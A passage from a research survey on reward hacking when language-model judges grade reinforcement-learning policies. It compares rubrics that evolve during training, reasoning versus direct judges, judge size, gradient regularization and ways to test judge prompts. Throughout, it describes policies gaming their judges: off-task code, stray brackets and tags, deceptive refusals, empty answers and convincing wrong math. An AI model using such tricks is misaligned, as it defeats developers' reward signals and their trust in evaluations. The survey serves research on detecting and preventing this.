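Kim and colleagues tested only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, because larger ones didn't fit in their hardware's memory. They chose it partly because it had plenty of room to improve. A stronger policy would rarely respond to an essay task as if it were a chat, and its ways of exploiting the judge might be subtler than those MPO corrected. They also didn't try a judge smaller than 32 billion parameters.

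No independent group appears to have replicated MPO, but later work supports the reason for trying it. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers must check a reward on the policy's current answers, since fixed criteria can miss behavior that emerges during training. Later work also adds to doubts about letting models write the criteria unchecked. When Dai and colleagues had a model write rubrics for new tasks, nearly 99% failed a test in which an honest answer had to beat a deliberately useless one by a clear margin. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter writer, uses expert human writing as an outside standard when it revises its rubrics, but warns that rubrics developed partly against its own model may remain biased toward that model. MPO has no outside standard for its essays and relies only on the meta-reward model's assessment of the judge's evaluations.

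## What other methods update the criteria during training, and do they prevent exploitation?

Meta Policy Optimization rewrites one rubric for each type of task on a fixed schedule, without testing the new rubric before the judge uses it. Other methods usually keep a separate rubric for each training question and try to base changes on firmer evidence. This evidence may be a comparison between the policy's own answers, a strong answer from another model, a trial run of the new criteria, or a known correct outcome. Some methods change the criteria at every training step, while others change them only at a scheduled check or at the end of a training round. Chen and colleagues distinguish criteria that come from past failures from criteria that come from differences between candidate answers, and several of these methods use both.

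These methods all write new criteria while the policy trains. Rubric Dropout, from Yang, Guo and colleagues, only varies which existing criteria count, and *RubricArmor* (2026) makes its repairs before training.

### New criteria from the policy's latest answers

DR Tulu is an agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained it from Qwen3-8B, with GPT-4.1 writing the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Before training, software searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 turns the results into a first set of criteria that stays in force throughout. Each training step then works as follows:

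1. The policy writes several reports on the same question.
2. GPT-4.1 reads all the reports, what each search found, and the current criteria, and then writes new criteria. Positive ones reward a strength or a relevant fact that the rubric lacks. Negative ones penalize a bad habit, such as copying passages word for word from sources to make the citations look precise.
3. The judge scores every report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
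4. Software deletes any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a fixed number from the top.

The ranking favors criteria that split the reports evenly, which aren't always the most important ones. If four of eight reports meet a criterion about layout, its standard deviation is 0.5. A criterion that singles out the one report with a dangerous claim has a standard deviation of 0.33, so the software would delete it before the layout criterion.

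Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's Deep Research at 64.9. Training also rewarded format, searching and citations separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the changing criteria. *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach from the final report to each stage of the work, with separate criteria for planning, research, review and writing.

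*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from a control, which is either the untrained policy or the policy from one step earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini lists the differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates. Eight comparisons per question produce about eight new criteria. These count alongside the original human-written ones for that step only and are not carried over to the next time the question comes up.

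In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get 9 points each, but one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility in acid, while the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing the answers can reveal this difference, which the rubric's author didn't foresee.

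Rezaei and colleagues support the method with a bound. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, and that the rubric contains only some of them. Then

size of (true update − rubric update) ≤ C · Σ|w|

where the sum runs over the weights of the missing criteria, and C depends on how strongly the policy's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. Every true criterion that the method adds lowers the limit. The bound doesn't cover a new criterion that is wrong, or a judge that misapplies a correct one.

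Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 1,500 everyday questions and 1,864 science and math questions. The new criteria improved results by up to 8% compared with the fixed human-written rubrics.

### Revising the rubric against a strong answer

Li, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE* that comparing a policy's own answers with each other picks up incidental differences, and that a judge that isn't shown a good answer will miss new exploits. They therefore had GPT-4.1, with the rubric in its prompt, write a strong answer to each question, called an anchor. They kept about 9,000 questions whose anchors both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 had accepted.

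At each step, their method takes the policy's highest-scoring answer to a question, since that is where a successful trick is most likely to appear. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compares it with the anchor on every criterion that the answer met. What happens next depends on the result:

- If the answer met a criterion through a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. An answer that breaks a prohibition gets a reward of zero, so points from other criteria can't make up for it.
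- If the judge finds no trick, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and sharpens or adds a criterion to capture it. The difference may favor either answer.

One user asked for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", so the policy wrote Python code. The judge then added a rule against programming scripts. In another case, the policy gave a vague answer to a question about music and plant growth, and the judge changed the criterion to require at least two named studies or experiments.

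Li, Song and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with various rewards. Arena-Hard 2.0 tests answers to varied requests, and InfoBench and FollowBench test how well a model follows instructions.

| Criteria in training | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench (strict score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric plus two general rules against hacking | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
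| Online elicitation | 3.2 | 79.0 | 61.1 |
| CARE, repairs only | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| CARE, repairs only, without anchors | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| CARE, sharpening only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
| CARE, both | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

Online elicitation did better than the fixed rubric on one test and worse on the other two, so its advantage in the original experiments may not carry over to other data.

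Gemini 3 Pro also compared the policies' answers with GPT-4.1's on 300 questions outside the training set. With the fixed rubric, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. With the two general rules, it began to fall around step 220. With CARE, it was still rising when the run ended, reaching 47%. Retraining with three random seeds reproduced the late improvement.

CARE has an advantage over the fixed rubric because it draws on GPT-4.1's answers throughout training. Copying those answers can't account for the whole gain, since fine-tuning the model directly on them gave scores of only 1.3, 82.2 and 61.7. A more informative comparison would use the anchors to improve the rubric before training and then freeze it, but the main experiment didn't include this.

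### Testing a change before adopting it

*EvoRS* tests each proposed change to the reward before adopting it. Every five steps, a designer model reads recent answers and a record of how each part of the reward scored them. If it finds a failure, it proposes several changes. Software then scores the same answers under the current reward and under each proposal. A proposal replaces the current reward only if it corrects the failure without disturbing the rewards for sound answers or erasing useful differences within a group.

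The designer can also change how the judge scores a criterion and how to combine the scores. For example, if answers contain invented statistics, adding a criterion about sources may hardly lower the overall rating, whereas a separate penalty would lower it more.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on writing and role-play, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. In the table, quality is the average score from three other judges, and the hacking rate is how often outputs contained tricks from a fixed list. The researchers wrote this list before comparing methods and hid it from the designer.

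| Reward | Writing: quality | Writing: hacking rate | Role-play: quality | Role-play: hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed general rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| DR Tulu's method | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

DR Tulu's method reduced hacking in writing compared with the fixed rubrics but increased it in role-play, and it didn't improve quality in either. A rival team ran this test on tasks far from the web research the method was designed for, so the results are weak evidence about DR Tulu itself. They still show that adding criteria drawn from current answers isn't enough to prevent exploitation.

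### Training the model that writes the criteria

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, train the rubric writer as well as the policy. One Qwen3-8B model plays both parts, using different prompts, and a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, serves as the judge and never changes. For 50 steps, the policy trains on the judge's scores. For the next 50, the rubric writer trains on pairs of answers in which one is supposed to be better, and its reward is

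0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse one) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

If a valid rubric leads the judge to score the better answer 0.8 and the worse one 0.5, the rubric writer receives a reward of 0.51. No person labels the pairs; the method mainly treats an answer from the current policy as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier.

This reward favors criteria that a small judge can check easily. For one math problem, the trained rubric put 80% of the weight on whether the answer gave a maximum area of 144. Across 100 test questions, the share of criteria that were just labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that named a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

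The policy trained with this method averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 66.7% for one trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics with the same judge. Without the coding test HumanEval+, the lead shrinks from 2.6 points to 0.3. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark of the 12, the policy scored 42.2, below the other policy's 45.5. The evidence that this method helps with essays is therefore weak.

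### Frozen and evolving criteria under the same budget

The most useful experiments vary only whether the criteria change during training. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases by searching legal databases. One reward scored its search queries against a rubric, and another depended on whether it predicted the right law articles, charges and prison term.

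The rubric stays fixed while the policy trains for a round. The policy then works through cases again, and a language model compares attempts at the same case that led to better predictions with those that led to worse ones. The model proposes criteria that might explain the difference and merges them with the old ones. Software tests the combined criteria on held-out pairs of attempts and keeps those that consistently give higher scores to the queries from the better attempt.

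With the same data and number of steps, the overall score was 59.9 without the rubric, 60.4 with the initial rubric kept fixed and 61.5 with the evolving one. On cases with a single defendant, accuracy was 60.0% both without the rubric and with the fixed one. The evolving rubric raised it to 61.2%, or about 35 more correct predictions out of 3,000. The researchers don't report repeating the training runs, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

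*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a related setting. Its method improves an agent's harness (its instructions and tools) without changing the model's weights. A frozen rubric for diagnosing the agent's mistakes gave slightly worse results than no rubric (44.4 against 45.8), while an evolving rubric gave 53.7.

The table also includes two comparisons from other methods. Each row has its own scale.

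| Experiment | What stayed frozen | Frozen | Evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalEvolver | The initial rubric | 60.4 | 61.5 |
| *When the Critic Falls Behind* | The initial rubric | 44.4 | 53.7 |
| EvoRS, writing | The final reward of an EvoRS run | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| EvoRS, role-play | The final reward of an EvoRS run | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| EvoLM | A rubric writer trained beforehand | 68.3 | 69.3 |

The EvoRS rows include a kind of experiment that is missing for Meta Policy Optimization, in which a new policy is trained from the start with the finished reward system. A policy trained with the plain rubric that EvoRS starts from scored 56.3 on writing and 59.9 on role-play, and the new policy did hardly better. So most of EvoRS's gain came from changing the reward as the policy changed, at least in role-play, where the gain was large.

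EvoLM's results give less support to continual change. The frozen and evolving runs in the table trained the rubric writer on different kinds of pairs. With the same kind of pairs, the evolving version led by only 0.6 points in one comparison and 0.3 in another. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reported an average of 70.0 with an even smaller judge. The later version reports 67.9 with a judge of that size and a different reward for the rubric writer. Changes in set-up can therefore matter more than whether the criteria evolve.

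The rubric writer's ability can also matter more than whether it keeps changing during training. A Llama 3.1 8B policy that evolved together with its own criteria averaged 43.8, while another trained on criteria from the finished, frozen Qwen rubric writer averaged 46.9.

### What counts as resisting exploitation

DR Tulu, online elicitation, EvoLM and LegalEvolver mainly offer evidence of higher final quality, which is indirect evidence about exploitation. A policy can improve overall and still exploit its judge, as two policies did in Wang and colleagues' planted-bias experiments.

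Win rates began to decline later with CARE than with the fixed rubric. The fixed rubric stopped helping after about 100 steps, while CARE was still helping after 300.

For Rubric Dropout, Yang, Guo and colleagues define hacking as the gap between the training reward and an independent measure of quality. That gap is hard to interpret when the criteria change, because a stricter rubric can lower the reward and shrink the gap even if the answers stay the same. *MetaRubric* (2026), which also adapts the rubric to the policy's answers, evaluates the policy on a separate test set with a panel of three stronger judges.

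EvoRS counts known tricks, which is the clearest of these measures but can't detect a trick that isn't on the list. It also compares the rewards for 480 groups of answers with blind preference rankings. At most points in training, the EvoRS method's rewards agreed with the rankings better than the other methods' did. The method reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, since 6.5% of its writing outputs still contained a listed trick.

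### Rewards from different steps aren't comparable

As with Meta Policy Optimization, the training reward no longer shows whether answers are improving once the rubric has changed, so the researchers usually measure progress with something that stays fixed. Rezaei and colleagues score their policies on test rubrics that contain none of the new criteria. Li, Song and colleagues use win rates against GPT-4.1's answers. Yang, Tan and colleagues check each round's policy with the same measure of correct legal predictions.

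CARE's training reward dipped around steps 100 and 200, which its developers plausibly attribute to rubric updates. The policy takes about 94 steps to go through the 9,000 questions, and a revised rubric takes effect only when its question comes up again, so grading became stricter at the start of the second and third passes. Someone watching only the reward might have stopped the run at the first dip.

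An outside measure solves the monitoring problem, but changing the criteria could still disrupt learning. GRPO is partly protected because it compares only answers to the same question, scored with the same rubric. Meta Policy Optimization used PPO, which is less protected because its reward predictions become partly outdated each time the criteria change.

Li, Xin and colleagues varied how often EvoLM switches between training the policy and training the rubric writer. Switching every 2 steps didn't make training fail, but it gave the lowest average score, 67.9, compared with 69.3 for every 50 steps and 68.7 for every 100.

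### The model that revises the criteria may share the judge's blind spots

In both CARE and LegalEvolver, Qwen2.5-72B revises the criteria and also applies them. EvoLM goes further by having one model write both the answers and the criteria. For example, if the model wrongly calculates a maximum area of 140, its rubric may reward that mistake.

The main defense against exploitation in these methods is to give the reviser information that the policy didn't have. DR Tulu's rubric writer receives the results of several searches, CARE's judge receives an anchor, and LegalEvolver's criteria come from attempts that software has compared with real court decisions.

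Li, Song and colleagues found that human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about tricks when it had an anchor and 67.1% when it didn't. The policy trained without anchors did worse than the fixed-rubric policy on both InfoBench and FollowBench, so revising the criteria without outside evidence can be worse than leaving them fixed.

However, an anchor can't reveal a flaw that it shares with the policy's answer, and using one doesn't guarantee a good new criterion. For example, if the criterion requires two named studies on plants and music, a small policy could invent them, and a judge that can't look them up may give it credit.

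A more basic weakness of EvoLM is that it assumes the policy's later answers are better than its earlier ones. If the policy has learned to pad its essays, its later ones will be more padded, and the rubric writer will earn a higher reward for criteria that favor padding. Li, Xin and colleagues tried two other ways of making pairs that don't depend on this assumption, and both gave an average of 68.6. Most of their benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so they would reveal a collapse in math or coding but not a habit of padding.

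LegalEvolver has the firmest outside evidence, since courts decided the cases. Most open-ended tasks have nothing like it.

### New criteria may only chase the last exploit

A prohibition written after the policy discovers a trick doesn't affect the training steps that already rewarded it, and the policy may move on to another trick. Li, Song and colleagues say that CARE also sharpens criteria before the policy exploits them, and they tested repairs and sharpening separately. With repairs alone, the win rate stayed fairly steady but leveled off early. With sharpening alone, it rose quickly, peaked around step 200 and then fell. It kept rising only when the two were combined. Repairs therefore seem to offer some protection, but they don't improve the policy much by themselves.

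CARE's prohibitions also apply only to the question that prompted them. The rule against programming scripts doesn't apply when another user asks for a film script. The policy trains on each question about three times in 300 steps, so at most two revisions of a question's rubric can take effect.

DR Tulu's method, by contrast, can delete a criterion that has worked. Once every report stops copying from its sources, all the reports score the same on the criterion against copying, and software removes it. If copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again.

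EvoRS keeps a record of past failures and attempted repairs for the designer to consult. Removing that record lowered role-play quality from 65.7 to 62.4, which suggests that remembering old exploits helps. Quality fell to 63.9 when the designer had to accept a proposal and could no longer keep the current reward.

It is unclear how long any of these defenses would last. In Wang and colleagues' planted-bias experiments, the policies took more than 450 steps to start exploiting a bonus for self-praise. CARE's policy was still improving at step 300 and could still find something to exploit later, though the two studies used different models and data.

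## How much can a better prompt fix, and how much depends on the judge model?

When a policy exploits its judge, the problem may be the prompt or the judge model. A developer can edit the prompt in minutes, but improving the model is much harder. Rewriting the criteria during training helps only if the judge can apply them.

A judge can't be relied on to penalize flaws that its prompt doesn't mention, which is the argument for blaming the prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy against a capable judge that applied its rubric well, and the answers still got worse in ways that the rubric hardly covered. The prompt can also determine whether a run succeeds when the judge model stays the same. In Kim and colleagues' essay experiments, for example, one prompt led a policy to write only titles.

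Evidence that the judge model is at fault comes from tasks where the prompt leaves nothing out. For a math problem, "Is this answer correct?" describes exactly what the developer wants, yet policies exploit judges there too. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school math problems, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and train on the verdicts. The answer format left no room for long reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers also became more convincing to other judges. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the wrong answers before Qwen3-4B was trained and 77% afterward. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers passed.

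### Judges that reason before they score

Liu and colleagues kept the main judging rules the same and varied the judge. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length and then scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores. Some models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output only the score. Others, with up to 8 billion, learned to reason first, initially by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, then used the gold judge to score the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

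Policies hacked the judges that gave only a score, whatever the judge's size. The researchers then had the gold judge write a rubric for each request, and put it in the prompt of a 14-billion-parameter score-only judge, both during fine-tuning and while it scored the policies. The policies still hacked this judge, although the rubrics raised its agreement with the gold judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, the judge's agreement before fine-tuning was 41.7 without rubrics and 60.9 with them. After fine-tuning, it was 87.8 without rubrics and 89.7 with them.

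| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold scores late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, score only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement alone | 86.0 | Low |

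Agreement with the gold judge doesn't explain these results. The two 4B judges agreed with it almost equally well, but only the one that had imitated its reasoning led to high gold scores. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement and still failed.

The amount of reasoning mattered too. The 8B judge led to the best policies when it wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per score, and to the most severe hacking when it wrote only 43. However, the 43-token version also had fewer training examples. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, since an ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned without fine-tuning improved the policies very little.

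The high gold scores don't mean that the answers were good. The Llama policy, which fooled the gold judge with refusals, also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 is the judge. That put it just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). GPT-4.1 evidently has some of the same weaknesses as the gold judge, though the two Qwen policies did not do as well on that benchmark. A judge trained to reason like the gold judge probably shares some of its weaknesses too, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool the other.

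### Judges that answer directly

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports nearly the opposite ranking. The researchers trained policies to write short stories. They made a gold judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. It gave its verdict without reasoning and was correct on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models on its verdicts, some to answer directly and others to reason first. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges matched the gold judge more often at every size.

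The policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, were then trained by direct preference optimization on fresh pairs of their own stories. In eight comparisons with the same policy and judge size, the direct judge led to the higher peak gold rating seven times. Its average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 67%. Policies trained on reasoning judges also fell further from their peak by the end of training, by 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained on direct judges. In one run, the reasoning judge's own rating of its policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

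A judge can become more accurate and still train a worse policy. A 4B reasoning judge matched the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of its own training and on 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Reasoning judges did better | Direct judges did better |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Requests of many kinds | Short stories |
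| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, which reasons first | Qwen3-32B, which answers directly |
| How judges learned to reason | Imitating the gold judge, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning alone |
| Form of the verdict | Mainly a score from 0 to 9 | A choice between two answers |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Direct preference optimization, about 460 steps |

The way the judges learned to reason probably explains part of the difference. The story judges had no imitation stage, because their gold judge wrote no reasoning for them to imitate. When Liu and colleagues skipped that stage, policies hacked their reasoning judges too. This could explain why the reasoning judges did badly with stories, but not why the direct judges did better.

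Each gold judge may also have favored policies trained with a judge that worked the same way it did. The gold judge that reasoned gave high ratings to policies trained with reasoning judges, while the one that answered directly preferred policies trained with direct judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises a similar concern about its own result. When a different, larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one from the direct judge's policy only 42 times.

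Training length could also matter. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, gold scores under reasoning judges rose slowly until step 700 to 1,000 and then rose sharply. The story runs may have ended before any such jump, or before the policies trained on direct judges collapsed. The step counts aren't directly comparable, though, since a step covers a different amount of data in each experiment. The form of the verdict is a less likely explanation, because Liu and colleagues also tried judges that compared two answers, and the reasoning judge again did better.

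Neither group had people rate the trained policies' answers. A developer can often turn a judge's reasoning on or off with one line of the prompt, but these results don't show that either choice is generally safer.

Judge size had a clearer effect on the stories. The judge prompt contained no criteria and only asked which reply better fulfilled the instruction. With a 4B policy and a direct judge, replacing the 4B judge with a 14B one raised the peak gold rating from 1488 to 1719, which implies a 79% expected win rate over the policy trained with the smaller judge. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8B model did slightly better than the 14B.

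### The judge's ability and its lead over the policy

A larger judge may be harder to exploit because it is better at judging, or because it is more capable relative to the policy. If relative capability is the reason, a judge that works well now could become easy to exploit once the policy improves to a similar level.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the effects of the prompt and the judge model by testing 12 pairings of policies and judges of various sizes. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of new grade-school math problems before reinforcement learning. Each of the eight judges received the problem, the policy's solution and the same question: "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The judges had no reference answer and did not reason before replying.

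Some judges accept many wrong answers before training starts. Wang therefore measured how far training had moved a judge from its starting point toward accepting every wrong answer:

fooled share = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training, and F is the rate later in training. If a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later, its fooled share is 0.59/0.73, or about 0.81. The table shows the results for the smaller policy. The later figures are averages over steps 101 to 150. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one.

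| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted later | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 |

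Within each model family, policies fooled the larger judge less, but size alone doesn't determine the result. The fooled share for judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85. These judges all had the same prompt, so differences in wording can't explain the gap, although another wording might have suited some of them better.

None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' mistakes seem to have limited its gains. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the wrong answers that judges accepted were fluent solutions with a faulty plan or an arithmetic error. For example, the 7B judge accepted a solution in which the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

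To compare the judge's ability with its lead, Wang defined the lead as

lead = log-odds(judge's AUC) − log-odds(policy's accuracy)

The size of a judge's lead over the policy does not explain how quickly the judge was fooled. The 3B Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and its fooled share reached one half after about 26 steps. The 7B judge had a lead of only 1.49 over the larger policy, but its fooled share took 90 steps to reach one half. In a second comparison of two judge-policy pairings, the judge with the larger lead again reached that point sooner, after 19 steps compared with 37.

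Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled share (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation between the fooled share and the lead was −0.30, too weak to distinguish from zero. This suggests that the judge's ability matters more than the lead, but 12 pairings are too few to establish this. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy is clearly better at solving them than its judge.

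### Gradient regularization

A developer who can't afford a better judge can change how the policy learns from the one available. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) assume that many exploits are narrow peaks in the reward, while real quality changes more gradually between similar answers. For example, an odd piece of formatting may sharply raise the judge's score without improving the answer.

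In each training step, software computes a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the policy's weights raise the reward fastest. The gradient's norm measures how steep that rise is. Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty for steepness, so training maximizes

average reward − γ × (gradient norm)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the software computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again. In one math experiment, this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers. Unlike a KL penalty, gradient regularization lets the policy move far from its starting point as long as it avoids steep peaks.

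The team tested the method on grade-school math with a weak judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The judge's prompt included the correct solution and instructions to score correctness from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Reward and penalty in training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Weak judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Weak judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
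| Weak judge, gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Answer-checking program, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Answer-checking program, gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the policy fooled the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, even though the judge's prompt included the correct solution. Gradient regularization prevented much of the damage without changing the prompt or the judge. Training with it on this weak judge also matched the result of training without a penalty on a 4B judge, and took slightly less time. A program that checked the answers still worked better than the judge in every case. The figures for the larger policy appear to come from single runs, while those for the smaller one are averages of three runs.

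The method may not help when a judge overrates a broad class of answers, because then there is no narrow peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues warn that regularization could even steer the policy toward such answers, though they did not see this happen. Fluent solutions with wrong results, like those in Wang's experiment, may be one such class, but neither team tested the method on them.

### Which failures can a prompt reach?

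Rewriting the prompt can fix an omission if the writer knows which criterion is missing and the judge can assess whether a response meets it. A conciseness criterion usually satisfies both conditions, but a rule against invented statistics does little if the judge can't identify them.

Instructions can also help a judge use an ability it already has. Zhou tested a judge that could solve about 93% of the problems by itself. When told to recompute each solution, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, because seeing a finished answer swayed its calculation. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to give its own final answer before using the policy's, though it could still see the policy's answer. In self-play training with the revised procedure as the reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero.

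This remedy works only as well as the judge can solve the task. If a judge works out its answer independently and accepts only exact matches, a wrong answer passes only when the judge makes the same mistake. Zhou therefore derives the limit

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − share of problems the judge solves

where the share covers the problems that the policy got wrong. For a judge that solves 93% of them, the limit is 7%. Wang's Qwen2.5 1.5B judge solved 60.5% of new problems. If it did equally well on the ones the policy got wrong, the limit would be about 40%. That is far below the 99% of wrong answers it came to accept, but still leaves a policy plenty to exploit. Wang did not try the procedure.

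Having the judge commit to its own answer first offers less protection for essays, because they have no final answer to match. On the difficult questions in Arena-Hard-V2, the prompt already tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the others. A Llama policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a pairwise reasoning judge still used similar deception to score 86.2% on those questions, close to o3's 86.8%.

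Rewording the prompt also helped least with deception. Liu and colleagues' prompt already had a rule against deceptive answers. They changed its format, content and structure, and added rules aimed at the specific pattern they had found, but the gold judge still failed to detect that pattern. They don't give the wording of these revised prompts or describe training a new policy with them, so a better instruction may exist.

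A prompt's effect depends on the judge, as it did with Kim and colleagues' expert rubric, so this evidence doesn't establish a fixed share of failures that better prompts could prevent.

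## How can a judge prompt be tested before it is used as a reward?

A developer has to test the prompt and the judge together, because a prompt's effect depends on the judge. The usual test compares the judge's verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of answers. This is a reasonable first test, because a judge that misgrades ordinary answers will probably train a poor policy. But a judge that agrees closely with the labels can still accept a rare kind of bad answer, which training then makes common. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks for reward models have the same problem, because their answers may differ substantially from the ones the policy writes.

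Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in use. They first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from one fixed policy, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers. They then trained policies with 17 reward models, using PPO. Some reward models with low benchmark scores trained poor policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good ones. Some high scorers did worse because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the benchmark is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

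A more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on math problems with known answers. A program accepted answers that matched the reference, and a small LLM judge rechecked the ones it rejected. Fine-tuning the judge raised the share of correct answers it recognized from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were also more likely to be correct. Yet the best policy trained with the fine-tuned judge averaged 55.6% on six math tests, compared with 57.3% for the original judge and 55.0% for the program alone. After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards jumped, and GPT-4o's grades for the policy's answers later fell steeply, because the policy had learned to submit answers with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed that many judges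 accept such answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, agreed closely with people on real answers (a kappa of 0.88) but accepted 66.8% of the empty ones on average.

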